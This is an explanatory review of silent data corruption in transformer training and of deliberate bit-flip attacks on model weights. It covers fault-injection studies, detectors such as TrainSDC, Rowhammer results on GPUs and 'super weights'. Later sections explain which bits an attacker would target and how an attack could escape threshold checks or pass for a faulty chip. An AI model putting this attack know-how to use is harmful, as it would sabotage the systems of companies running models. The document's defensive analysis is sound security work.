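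Finally, each run had only one defective GPU, on the grounds that defects rarely interact at realistic rates. That assumption is reasonable for 16 GPUs, but a cluster of 10,000 might have ten defective ones. If each had a fault rate of 0.01, which was harmless in the simulations, errors would occur in almost 10% of steps. That is above the rate of 0.05 at which a single defect started to do damage, although each error would be averaged with results from many more healthy chips.

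## Which computations inside a transformer are most sensitive to a wrong number

Tyagi and colleagues divided the results they corrupted into only three kinds, but a single transformer layer involves many more separate calculations. A company that can't check them all needs to know which ones matter most. Other researchers have tried to find out by choosing more precisely where to introduce each error.

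### Errors that stay in the optimizer

In an early study of this kind, published in 2023, He and colleagues simulated single bit flips in an accelerator, mostly while it trained image-recognition models. More than 80% of the flips did not significantly change the final accuracy. Some of the others did damage that lasted for thousands of steps, because a wrong gradient had entered the optimizer's running averages. An average that keeps 99.99% of its value at each step takes about 440,000 steps to fall from 10^19 to 1.

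He and colleagues therefore compared the averages with a fixed limit at every step, and repeated the last two steps if any average exceeded it. The check slowed training by at most 0.025%. The limits they calculated were all below 100, while the averages that ruined a run in this way were above 200 million, so the check had plenty of room for error.

Altenbernd and colleagues doubt that a fixed limit suits language models, whose gradients can vary widely in normal training. They also object that it flags harmless errors as well as harmful ones. If the software clips the gradient to a norm of 1, no element of the gradient or its running averages can exceed 1, so a limit of 20 would never raise an alarm unless the fault occurred in the optimizer's own calculation.

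A check is still necessary with clipping, because one run on Amazon's faulty nodes diverged despite it. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* also describes capping every gradient element at a fixed size. Caps of 0.005 and 0.001 didn't prevent divergence. A cap of 0.0002 did, but it raised the loss on healthy hardware from 2.61 to 2.67.

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads*, studied one-off errors in language models on a much larger scale, injecting them into forward results, gradients and the optimizer's averages in more than 300,000 runs. Tyagi and colleagues report that these runs took just over 5,000 hours of computing in total, or about a minute each, compared with an hour and a half for each NVIDIA run. A minute is long enough to see a crash or a sudden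 jump in the loss, but not damage that builds up over thousands of steps. Yu and colleagues also built LLMFT, a detector that learns to recognise faults from statistics of the training run.

### Bit flips inside matrix instructions

Altenbernd and colleagues injected their errors closer to the hardware. Their tool interrupts a GPU just before a matrix-multiply instruction, flips a bit in one of the inputs, and restores it as soon as the instruction finishes. The flip directly corrupts only that calculation, but the wrong result spreads through the rest of the step as it would after a real fault.

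The researchers tested a model with 60 million weights that used five matrix-multiplication programs in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. They put errors into one program at a time. Flipping the top exponent bit produced NaNs in almost all of the programs, but almost all the errors that raised the final loss were in the backward pass. The gradient norm was normally about 2. Some backward errors raised it to between 100 and 10^19, and a few made it infinite, while forward errors barely changed it.

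This seems to contradict Tyagi and colleagues' finding that errors in forward results crashed about 60% of runs, but the two studies introduced different kinds of errors. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in the inputs to a small part of the GPU's work, while Tyagi and colleagues' NVIDIA simulations altered whole blocks of finished results.

The fault's position on the chip made little difference. When the researchers moved one harmful fault around the GPU, the final loss stayed close to 4.6, compared with 4.30 without faults. This is to be expected, since a simulated flip is the same wherever it occurs, but real defects differ from one circuit to another.

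How often the fault occurred mattered much more. Over 1,000 steps, an error at every step raised the final loss to 7.38, and an error in one step out of ten raised it to 4.77. With an error in one step out of 100, the loss was 4.33, and a single error in the whole run had no measurable effect. An error lasting nine consecutive steps raised the loss to 4.35, about as much as ten scattered errors did.

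#### Repeating a suspicious update

Because the optimizer decides how far a bad gradient moves the weights, Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of the update itself. For each group of weights, they calculate the root mean square of the changes, and they take the largest result. They then raise an alarm if

change in update size > normal change / (0.05 × √(rise in gradient norm))

If the gradient norm rises by 1, the update size has to change by more than 20 times its average change during the warm-up period to raise an alarm. If the norm rises by 100, twice that average is enough. An infinite or NaN gradient norm always raises an alarm.

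The formula sets an infinite threshold when the gradient norm stays the same or falls, so the check misses any fault that only shrinks gradients. It is also better at detecting widespread damage than a single bad weight. A corrupted gradient moves its weight by about three learning rates, and in a group of a million weights that hardly changes the root mean square.

After an alarm, the software repeats the step. The researchers tested this on three models for 10,000 steps. About once every 100 steps, they injected a fault lasting one to five steps into the two backward programs where errors had done the most harm.

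| Weights in model | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

When steps were not repeated, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. The check prevented this and slowed training by about 1%. But the researchers had chosen faults that cause large jumps in the gradient, which are the easiest for this check to detect. They also switched the fault off while repeating the step. A defective GPU could make another error during the repeat, and if it made exactly the same one, the software would treat the alarm as false.

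### Queries and keys against values

Xia and colleagues compared the calculations inside a transformer layer. In attention, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each word. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key to get a score for the pair. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which attention uses to average the values.

The researchers trained two small models, SmolLM2 with 135 million weights and NanoChat-GPT with 124 million. In 1% of the steps, they corrupted 100,000 numbers in the output of one calculation by flipping four random bits in each. Each run lasted fewer than 1,000 steps, so it had about eight to ten faulty steps. They then measured how far the loss rose above that of a fault-free run, both at its worst and at the end.

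Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first, but they left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in the values and the feed-forward block caused large spikes in the loss that faded as training continued. Errors in the outputs of the normalization steps had both effects. The layer calculates its queries and keys from one of these outputs, which may explain part of the lasting effect.

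NanoChat-GPT normalizes its queries and keys after calculating them, which absorbed errors made during the calculation. Errors that occurred after the normalization were as harmful as in the other model, so the final queries and keys that enter attention are the vulnerable values.

A fixed number of errors corrupts a larger share of a small block of numbers than of a large one, which could have made some calculations look more sensitive than they are. The researchers therefore repeated the SmolLM2 test with exactly 1% of each block corrupted and found the same pattern. They also found it in a different layer, and when they cut the share of faulty steps to 0.1%, or about one step in a run of 814.

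#### Why softmax hides the error

An error in an attention score, however large, cannot push the output outside the range of the values being averaged. Suppose a word attends to two others, whose values are 1 and 3. If both scores are 2, softmax gives each word a weight of 0.5, and the output is 2. If a fault in a key raised the first score to 2 million, softmax would give the first word a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. The output would be 1, which is wrong but looks ordinary.

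A fault in a value has no such limit. If the 3 becomes 3 million, the output is about 1.5 million. The residual connection then adds this output to the layer's input, where such a large number is easy to spot. A change from 2 to 1 is even harder to notice after this addition, because the fault doesn't affect the layer's input.

The hidden error still does harm because it makes the model combine information from the wrong words, which affects the gradients for that step. Xia and colleagues say that the altered attention also affects later updates. That is plausible, but a wrong value also produces wrong gradients, so it doesn't explain why the damage from altered attention lasts while the damage from a wrong value fades. Clipping may be part of the reason. An error that causes a loss spike probably also enlarges the gradient, so clipping shrinks the whole gradient, but it doesn't reduce an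 error that leaves the gradient at its normal size.

Altenbernd and colleagues also found that softmax can mask errors. Faults in one forward program, apparently the one that calculates attention scores, raised the largest score to as much as 3 × 10^20 with little effect on the loss. The researchers found no lasting harm from such errors, but their test was less sensitive than that of Xia and colleagues. Their fault-free runs differed by about 0.006 in final loss, more than ten times as much as Xia's, so they would not have detected a small lasting effect.

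This result also suggests that monitoring the largest attention score could detect these errors. Attention scores normally change smoothly during training, so a sudden jump in the largest one is a strong sign of corruption, even if the loss looks normal. The check has to come before softmax. FlashAttention doesn't store the scores, so it would have to record the largest one as it computes them.

### Small gradients and the scaling factor

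The location of an error mattered much less in the backward pass. Most of the gradients that Xia and colleagues corrupted caused similarly large damage, because small gradients have many zeros among their exponent bits, so a flip usually enlarges them.

Xia and colleagues' remedy is to make the gradients larger while the chip is calculating them, with the same loss scaling that FP16 training uses. The software multiplies the loss, and with it every gradient, by 2^15, or 32,768, and divides the gradients by the same number just before clipping and the weight update:

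(2^15 × gradient) / 2^15 = gradient

The update is therefore the same as before. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it adds no rounding error as long as the numbers stay within the format's range. The purpose here is to change which bits are ones, whereas in FP16 it is to stop small gradients from becoming zero.

For example, a gradient of 2^−17, or about 0.000008, has the exponent field 01101110 in bfloat16. Exponent bit 4, the fifth from the right, is 0, and flipping it multiplies the gradient by 65,536. Scaling the gradient to 0.25 changes the field to 01111101, where bit 4 is 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536. The first error could dominate the update, while the second only removes one gradient's contribution.

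Scaling doesn't protect the top exponent bit, which is 0 with or without scaling. Flipping it turns an unscaled gradient of 2^−17 into 2^111. It turns the scaled gradient into 2^126, which also becomes 2^111 after the division. With four random flips among 16 bits, a quarter of the corrupted numbers have this bit flipped. Many of these errors probably did limited damage because they made the gradient norm infinite, and the software discards a step's gradient when that happens.

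The best factor depends on the model. If the factor is too small, many flips still enlarge the gradients, and if it is too large, some gradients overflow. Xia and colleagues count how often each exponent bit is 0 in fault-free training to estimate the damage flips would do at each possible factor. They tested nine factors on each of two larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. On Qwen, the predicted order of the factors agreed well with the measured damage (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). On Llama, the correlation was 0.65, and one that strong could occur by chance about one time in 15.

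The researchers also calculated the best factor for 154 saved checkpoints of another model, Pythia-1B. It changed often during warm-up, but 2^15 remained a good choice from step 4,000 to step 78,000, and 2^13 from there to the end of training at step 143,000. A company would therefore seldom need to adjust the factor. The researchers injected no faults in this test, so it does not show that the factor protects a long run.

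### What TrainSDC adds to the forward pass

TrainSDC, the system that Xia and colleagues built from these results, combines gradient scaling with two checks on the forward pass. One check calculates all queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. ByteDance's XOR fingerprint can miss two flips in the same bit position because they cancel out. TrainSDC makes this much less likely by adding a second fingerprint that also depends on where each number is in the block.

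The second check looks for errors that leave unusually large or small numbers. It compares the typical size of the values before and after a block adds its output to the residual connection. All GPUs hold the same weights, so the ratio between the two sizes should be similar on each. If the values grow by 10% on five GPUs and triple on the sixth, the sixth has probably made an error. The check takes little time because RMS normalization has already calculated the sizes, and the check covers only four layers in each model. If either check detects a possible error, the software discards the gradients and repeats the step.

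The researchers tested TrainSDC on Llama and Qwen, using six A100 GPUs. It slowed training by 1.65% on Llama, which has 16 layers, and by 6.76% on Qwen, which has 28. The table gives the rise in final loss compared with a fault-free run, first for Llama and then for Qwen.

| Protection | Slowdown | 10 numbers corrupted each time | 100,000 numbers corrupted each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.017, 0.023 | Both diverged |
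| Loss-spike check | About 0% | 0.017, 0.022 | 0.115, 0.125 |
| NaN and infinity check | About 0% | 0.017, 0.023 | 0.118, 0.127 |
| LLMFT | 13.5%, 5.6% | 0.017, 0.022 | 0.094, 0.105 |
| Update-size check | 12.1%, 11.2% | 0.011, 0.014 | 0.005, 0.004 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65%, 6.76% | Less than 0.0001 | 0.0006, 0.0006 |

The loss-spike check and ATTNChecker, which Liang and colleagues built to repair attention, were hardly better than the NaN check. Altenbernd and colleagues' update-size check was the only serious competitor. It worked better against 100,000 wrong numbers than against 10, because large errors change the update more and so raise an alarm more often.

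The comparison probably favours TrainSDC, because its designers chose the faults, ran the other methods themselves, and used LLMFT without retraining it for these models. The update-size check slowed training by 11 to 12% here but by only about 1% in Altenbernd and colleagues' own tests. The check takes almost the same time per update whatever the batch size, and Xia and colleagues used batches of 48 text sequences instead of 512, so it took up a larger share of each step.

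Even with TrainSDC, the weights drifted slightly. After training with 10 wrong numbers at a time, the protected models made the same top prediction as the fault-free ones for 99.1% of tokens, compared with 93 to 94% for unprotected models.

#### Which part does the work

Separate tests of query-and-key checking and gradient scaling suggest that errors in the queries and keys were not the main problem. With 10 wrong numbers at a time, checking only the queries and keys reduced the rise in final loss from 0.0172 to 0.0169 on Llama and from 0.0230 to 0.0215 on Qwen. Gradient scaling alone reduced it to 0.0003 on Llama and 0.0011 on Qwen. About half of the errors were in the forward pass, so most of the damage must have come from those in the backward pass. This agrees with Altenbernd and colleagues' finding that the backward pass is more sensitive.

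With 100,000 wrong numbers, no single part of the defense was enough. Scaling alone ended in infinite gradients, and each forward check alone left the loss about 0.1 too high. Xia and colleagues didn't test scaling and the size check together without the query and key check, so it is unclear how much that check's repeated calculation contributes.

The size check alone misses many errors. In a separate test, it detected 35% of errors on Llama and 15% on Qwen when 10 numbers were wrong. When 100,000 were wrong, it detected 85% on Llama and 67% on Qwen. Adding the query and key check raised detection of the small errors to between 41% and 43% in full training runs. One in 1,628 fault-free steps triggered a false alarm.

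Of the 797 forward errors that both checks missed, 231 were in the attention scores or the weights that softmax makes from them. TrainSDC repeats the calculation of queries and keys but not the multiplication that turns them into scores. Softmax hides an error in that multiplication just as well, and the checks missed the same number of errors whether 10 or 100,000 values were wrong. ByteDance's comparison of column sums in attention would catch many of these errors, so the two systems could complement each other.

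### An error at almost every step

Xia and colleagues injected 813 errors in 814 steps, while Google confirmed corruption in about one of every 6,700 steps of the Gemini 2.5 run. A high injection rate makes differences between calculations easier to measure, but it exaggerates the total damage and leaves training little time to recover between errors.

Flipping four bits in each number also makes the errors unusually severe. Altenbernd and colleagues found that only flips of the five highest exponent bits did measurable harm. A single random flip in a bfloat16 number hits one of those bits 31% of the time, while four random flips hit at least one 82% of the time. The defects that Tung and colleagues simulated also often flipped several bits, but many of the wrong values were zeros, which do less harm in a gradient.

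TrainSDC also assumes that errors are one-off, so that repeating a calculation on the same GPU will give the correct result. But the defects that companies have found in their clusters tend to recur. Most are irregular enough that a repeat would give a different answer and reveal the error, but the GPU could corrupt the repeated step too. The researchers switched off the faults before each repeat in these tests.

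The largest model in these comparisons had 1.3 billion weights, and the TrainSDC tests used only six GPUs. In a large cluster, averaging gradients across GPUs would dilute a moderately enlarged one, so scaling might matter less than it did in these tests. Errors in queries and keys would also be diluted, but they would still be harder to notice.

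## Random faults compared with bits chosen by an attacker

In all the experiments described so far, the damage was at least partly random. Even when researchers chose which calculation to corrupt, they usually left to chance which numbers in it went wrong. An attacker would choose those too. To measure how much that choice matters, other researchers have changed bits in the stored weights of trained models, either at random or by selection, and compared the resulting accuracy.

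### Image classifiers in 2019

The clearest comparisons of random and chosen bit flips date from 2019 and used image-recognition models, which are far smaller than today's language models. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) converted the weights of ResNet-18, which sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, to 8-bit integers, about 93 million bits in all. Thirteen chosen flips cut the model's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. In the larger ResNet-50, 11 chosen flips among 204 million bits had the same effect.

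These results depend on the number format. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a single flip can change a weight by at most about half its full range. When Rakin and colleagues left the weights in floating-point form, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly picked weight ruined ResNet-18.

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, studied 19 image models with 32-bit floating-point weights. They counted a flip as harmful if the model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy. In most of the models, 40 to 50% of the weights had at least one harmful bit, nearly always the top exponent bit. The chance that a single flip does harm therefore depends on how much the attacker controls. For VGG16, one of the larger models, the researchers estimated it as follows:

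| What the attacker can choose | Chance that one flip is harmful |
|---|---|
| The weight and the bit | 100% |
| The bit position, but not the weight | 42.1% |
| Neither | 1.32% |

The last figure is 42.1% divided by the 32 bits in each weight. At that rate, the chance of at least one harmful flip is more than half after 53 random flips.

Hong and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could not control where the flips landed in the program's memory, using records of 12 real memory setups. The attack damaged the model in an average of 15.6 of 25 runs per setup. It succeeded 24 times on the most vulnerable setup but only once on another. The program crashed in 6 of the 300 runs, so most of the damage was silent.

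These results seem to conflict with the older belief that neural networks tolerate random errors. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an image model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights. If each random flip had a 1.32% chance of being harmful, 2,600 flips would include about 34 harmful ones. The earlier study probably used a number format or a kind of error that kept the corrupted values small.

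The two 2019 papers also seem to disagree about 8-bit weights because they tested different kinds of faults. Hong and colleagues flipped one bit at a time and found that converting a small digit-recognition model to 8 bits reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 49% to zero. Rakin and colleagues flipped about a dozen bits that worked together and destroyed much larger 8-bit models. Low-precision integers therefore protect well against a random flip but much less well against a small, well-chosen set.

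### Language models

The largest study of random faults in finished language models is by Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*. They injected more than 13 million faults while models answered questions, translated, summarised and solved maths problems. Some faults changed one or two bits in a passing result, and others changed two bits in a stored weight. The researchers ignored single flips in memory because they assumed that ECC would repair them. (*Not All Errors Are Equal*, a similar study from 2026, does include single-bit memory faults, partly because some GPUs and some memory on the chip lack full ECC.)

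Performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst combination of model, task and fault type. Both figures are averages over many faults, so they are a poor guide to the effect of any single fault. An average loss of 2.28% could mean that every fault does slight harm, or that about one fault in 44 destroys the output and the rest have no effect.

The maths test suggests that the second description is closer for faults in weights. Sun and colleagues found that 13.28% of outputs were distorted, for example by meaningless or endlessly repeated words, and that the highest bits caused most of these cases. If a fault flips two random bits out of 16, there is a 12.5% chance that one of them is the top exponent bit. This is close to the share of distorted outputs, so flipping that bit probably distorts the output for almost any weight. The match varies between models, since Falcon3-7B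 gave fewer distorted outputs than Qwen2.5-7B.

Converting Qwen2.5-7B from bfloat16 to 8-bit or 4-bit integers made it almost immune to random faults, and it kept nearly 100% of its performance. But *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an attack in which three chosen flips took an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3% accuracy to zero. *SBFA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy after a single chosen flip in several language models and number formats. It also found critical bits in many layers and types of weight, so guarding just one part of a model wouldn't protect it.

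These attacks and the random tests used different models. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) comes closer to a paired comparison, using OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. In each of 500 trials, the researchers flipped a random 0.03% of the bits in its main weight matrices. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 trials (5.2%) and stayed near normal in most of the others. They then examined some of the failed trials and found single flips that were enough to cause the collapse.

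This allows a rough estimate of how many critical bits the model has. Its main matrices contain about 680 million bits, and each had a 0.03% chance of flipping, so each trial flipped about 200,000. If each collapse came from one critical bit, the model would need about 180 such bits to collapse in 5.2% of trials. Some collapses may have required several flips together, in which case there are fewer critical bits. An attacker who knew one of these bits could make the model collapse by flipping it alone, while 200,000 random flips did so in only about one trial in 20.

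| Model and weight format | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit (Rakin and colleagues) | 100 cost less than 1 point | 13 reduced it to guessing |
| VGG16, 32-bit (Hong and colleagues) | 1 is harmful 1.32% of the time | 1 is enough |
| OPT-125M, 8-bit (*Rotated Robustness*) | About 200,000 cause collapse 5.2% of the time | 1 can be enough |

Reports of attacks also tend to give the attacker's best result. According to *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), the damage from a single chosen bit varies with the model and the method of choosing, so a chosen flip isn't always disastrous.

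### Weights that a random test would miss

Changing a single weight can ruin a model even when the new value is small. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting one weight to zero could raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Llama-7B has one such "super weight" among its seven billion weights. Apple's summary of the research, *The Super Weight*, adds that removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, did only slight harm.

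Super weights are an exception to a pattern Hong and colleagues found in the image models, where only flips from 0 to 1, which enlarge a weight, did serious damage. Flipping a high exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks a weight to almost nothing. This is harmless for nearly every weight, but for a super weight it should have about the same effect as removal.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, removing the super weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. They found no effect in five other models and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they chose which weights to remove from those five by size alone, and Apple's researchers had already found that large weights are often unimportant. Those models may have no super weights, or the test may have removed the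 wrong weights.

Mixture-of-experts models can similarly depend on a few parts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B produced repetitive, uninformative text after three of its 6,144 experts were removed. Someone removing three experts at random would have about a one in 39 billion chance of picking those three. However, an expert contains many weights, so removing one is a much bigger change than flipping a bit.

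Even a very large random test is unlikely to find the worst case, as super weights illustrate. Suppose that all 13 million faults in the study by Sun and colleagues had hit stored weights in a single model with seven billion weights, one of them a super weight. The chance that any fault would have hit the super weight is only about 0.2%. The study measures average-case sensitivity well, which is the damage to expect from a random fault. It can't establish worst-case sensitivity, which is the damage from the most harmful fault possible and is what matters to an attacker.

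### An illustrative calculation

The following example uses an invented number of critical bits to show how far the two kinds of sensitivity can differ. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has

8 × 10^9 × 16 = 1.28 × 10^11 weight bits

Suppose that 100 of them are critical, meaning that flipping any one ruins the model. A million random flips would then hit an average of

10^6 × 100 / (1.28 × 10^11) ≈ 0.0008 critical bits

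The chance of hitting at least one critical bit is therefore about 0.08%. An even chance would take almost 900 million random flips, while an attacker who knows which bits are critical and can reach them needs only one.

The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed number of critical bits, and 100 is probably far too low for a bfloat16 model. If flipping the top exponent bit of almost any weight ruins the output, as the maths results suggest, the model has about 8 billion critical bits, one per weight. A random flip then has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting one, and a million random flips would be certain to ruin the model. The attacker's advantage shrinks from a factor of more than a billion to about 16.

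The assumption of 100 is more reasonable for a model with 8-bit weights. In OPT-125M, an estimated 180 bits are critical, or about one in 3.8 million. If a larger 8-bit model had the same proportion, which nobody has shown, a million random flips would have about a 23% chance of hitting at least one critical bit.

Critical bits can also be rare when the attacker wants a more specific result than a broken model. Hong and colleagues looked for single flips that made an image model misclassify one particular picture while its overall accuracy fell by less than 5%. In a small digit-recognition model, 141 of about 700,000 bits (0.02%) would make it read a certain 4 as a 6. A random flip had a 1.6% chance of doing general damage to the same model. Random faults are therefore weaker evidence about attacks with more specific aims.

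### Limits on the attacker's choice

A calculation that lets the attacker flip any bit assumes an ideal attacker, because in practice only some memory cells are weak enough to flip. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) first demonstrated Rowhammer on the memory of a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. They found only eight bits that flipped in the parts of memory they tested, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

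The researchers tried four of the eight flips on five image models with FP16 weights. Two hit the top exponent bit and cut accuracy from as much as 80% to less than 0.5%. The other two hit mantissa bits and had almost no effect. The researchers tried up to 50 randomly selected positions, rather than choosing which weight to damage, and reported the worst result. Eight attempts were usually enough. This supports the 2019 finding that, in floating-point models, the bit's position within a weight matters more than the choice of weight.

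Lin and colleagues assumed that ECC was switched off, which some cloud providers allow. Switching it on would have stopped their attack, but it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. *GPUThor* (2026), however, reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on GPUs and concludes that ECC isn't a secure defence, although NVIDIA recommends it as the main one. The small number of flips in 2025 was evidently due more to the method than to the hardware.

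### Where the analogy holds

A flipped bit does the same harm whether an accident or an attacker flipped it, but accidents and attackers don't produce the same faults equally often, and in large-scale training they usually affect different things. Some researchers treat the two kinds of fault as interchangeable. For example, *Silent Blindness* (2026), which tests hardware that detects malicious software, points out that a manufacturing defect or an ageing circuit can produce the same faulty states as an attacker, so its experiments can measure either security or reliability.

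#### Passing results and stored weights

The defective chips in training clusters mostly corrupted temporary results, such as activations and gradients, whereas a bit-flip attack typically changes a stored weight. Even the memory fault that ECC missed at ByteDance changed only a temporary value.

The difference matters because a model uses each weight again and again. Suppose that a layer processes 1,000 tokens at once. If the chip gets one output wrong, one number for one token is wrong. If one weight is wrong, it affects an output for all 1,000 tokens, and again for every token that the model writes afterwards. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, faults in weights distorted 13.28% of outputs on the maths problems, compared with about 1% for faults in passing results. (The normalisation steps between layers also contained many of the passing errors before they could spread.)

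Experiments on temporary results therefore probably understate the harm from a changed weight. The comparison is more complicated for training, because a wrong gradient can alter many weights at once, but these changes are usually small and nobody has chosen them for their effect.

#### How long the damage lasts

A changed weight in a finished model stays wrong only until someone reloads the model from disk, where the copy is still correct. An error during training is harder to undo because it may already be in the checkpoints, and there is no correct copy of the weights computed after the error.

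Continued training can also repair some damage, as in the simulated NVIDIA runs that recovered after a loss spike. A finished model normally gets no further training, so it can't recover this way. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting one super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to repair the damage. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance, and it did so through a different mechanism rather than by recreating the missing weight. This suggests that a model still in training might compensate for the loss of even a very important weight, although one repair of a small model is limited evidence. For a model already in service, reloading the weights is simpler and more complete.

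#### Repeated faults on one device

Defective chips and attacks both concentrate faults in particular places, whereas most random-fault studies spread them evenly over a model. A defective chip makes errors in the same circuit, often at the same bit positions. Rowhammer flips also tend to recur in the same weak memory cells.

The illustrative calculation has the same weakness, because a million errors from one defective circuit aren't independent draws from all the bits in a model. The chance of a disaster is close to zero if the circuit disturbs only low mantissa bits, and far higher than average if it disturbs the top exponent bit.

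#### Intent and knowledge

Random faults do not build on earlier ones, but an attacker who knows a critical bit in a model can use that knowledge against every copy, and anyone can study an open-weight model in advance. The knowledge can also apply to other models built from that one. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* selected bits in language models and flipped the same bits in versions extended to handle images. Accuracy fell by at least half in the configurations tested. Hong and colleagues had found a similar effect in image models that shared layers with a public one.

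Some defences are also less effective against an attacker than against random faults. Rakin and colleagues tried to harden a network by training it with harmful flips, much as developers train models on misleading inputs. This didn't help, because the network's 93 million bits always included other harmful ones. A defence that removes 99% of the critical bits makes a harmful random fault 100 times less likely, but an attacker may need to flip only one of those that remain.

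Limiting the size of activations reduced the share of vulnerable weights in AlexNet, another image model, from 47% to about 5% without any loss of accuracy. That is a large improvement against random faults, but an attacker who can choose which weight to corrupt would still have about three million vulnerable ones available.

### Which detectors carry over

None of these papers tests whether the checks that companies built for defective training chips detect bit flips chosen by an attacker in a finished model. The right-hand column of this table is therefore inferred from how each check works.

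| Check | Errors from a defective chip in training | One changed weight in a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | Misses wrong arithmetic | Repairs a single flip, but can miss several in one word |
| Comparing weights between copies | Misses errors that averaging has spread to every copy | Detects it if another copy is intact |
| Repeating a computation on the same GPU | Detects irregular errors | Misses it |
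| Checksum of a matrix multiplication | Detects many errors | Misses it, unless the sums come from the original weights |
| Stress test of the chip | Misses many defects | Misses it, because the arithmetic works |
| Watching for NaNs or a drop in quality | Detects some large errors | Detects a collapse, but not a subtle change |

The ranking of defenses by usefulness is almost reversed when an attacker chooses the bits. Repeated computations and matrix checksums, which were the most useful at ByteDance, miss a changed weight, while ECC and comparisons between copies are among the most direct protections against one.

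The matrix checksum would be useful for both if the chip used row sums saved when the model was loaded instead of recalculating them. In the earlier example, the rows of B were (5, 6) and (7, 8), with sums of 11 and 15. Suppose that B holds the weights and a flip turns the 8 into 16. The first row of the product is now (19, 38), which adds up to 57. If the chip recalculates the row sums of B, it gets 11 and 23, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 23 is also 57, so the check passes. If it uses the saved sums, it gets 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and the mismatch reveals the change. The saved sums must be stored where the attacker can't alter them.

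A finished model allows an even stronger check. Its weights should never change, so a company can calculate a hash when it loads the model and compare it with a new one at regular intervals, with no tolerance needed for rounding. A GPU that reads 3 terabytes per second could read the 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-weight model in about 5 milliseconds. Even if hashing took 100 times as long, one check a minute would use less than 1% of the GPU's time.

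This wouldn't work the same way during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step. It would also miss a flip that appears and disappears between two checks, and it doesn't protect temporary values such as the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier words.

Once a check finds a changed weight, the company still has to repair it. The simplest way is to reload the whole model. *BitFlipScope* and *LM-Fix* (2025) are systems designed to recover language models from flipped bits more quickly. *BitFlipScope* does this by locating the damage.

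#### Staying below a threshold

Designers of threshold checks for training can tolerate small errors because small random errors seldom do much harm. This reasoning fails against an attacker, who may have chosen a small change because it is harmful. Most tests of general quality would miss the bit flips that made an image model misread one picture while its overall accuracy stayed within 5% of normal.

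A quality test can also miss severe damage. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its score on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model could no longer predict text properly but could often still rank four given answers. Sun and colleagues found the same tendency with random faults, which lowered performance by 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on tasks where the model had to write. A company that checks a model in service should therefore also have it write text.

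Some exact checks also rely on errors being random. Irregular errors seldom cancel out in ByteDance's XOR fingerprint, but an attacker might choose flips that do. A cryptographic hash is safer because finding two sets of weights with the same hash is practically impossible. To stay undetected, an attacker would have to change something the hash doesn't cover, or act between two checks.

#### Passing for a faulty chip

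An attack could easily look like an accident at first. In the simulations by Hong and colleagues, random flips usually damaged the model without crashing the program, as silent corruption does. Engineers who see a model produce nonsense will probably reload it, then replace the GPU if the problem recurs. Either step could stop the attack for a while without revealing it.

A random fault and an attack could still leave different evidence. A GPU with defective arithmetic should eventually fail again in a replay or a stress test, but one whose memory was attacked should calculate correctly once it has the right weights. This test is unreliable because intermittent defects can disappear for months. ECC records may be more informative. ByteDance found no connection between ECC errors and its silent faults, but an attack on memory would probably cause some flips that ECC detects or repairs, so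 a burst of ECC errors deserves attention.

The changed bits could provide a better clue if engineers copy the weights from the GPU's memory before reloading the model. Comparing this copy with the original file shows exactly which bits changed. A flipped critical bit doesn't prove an attack, because engineers only investigate models that have failed, and any random flip that made a model fail must also have hit a critical bit.

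The number of harmless flips is more revealing. With 100 critical bits among 1.28 × 10^11, random faults would cause more than a billion harmless flips for each critical one. If a company compared the weights on all its machines and found one critical flip and hardly any others, an accident would be a very unlikely explanation. For a bfloat16 model in which one bit in 16 is critical, the same finding would be weak evidence of an attack, since random faults would cause only about 15 harmless flips for each critical one. The comparison would work best on low-precision models, where random and chosen flips also differ most in their effects.
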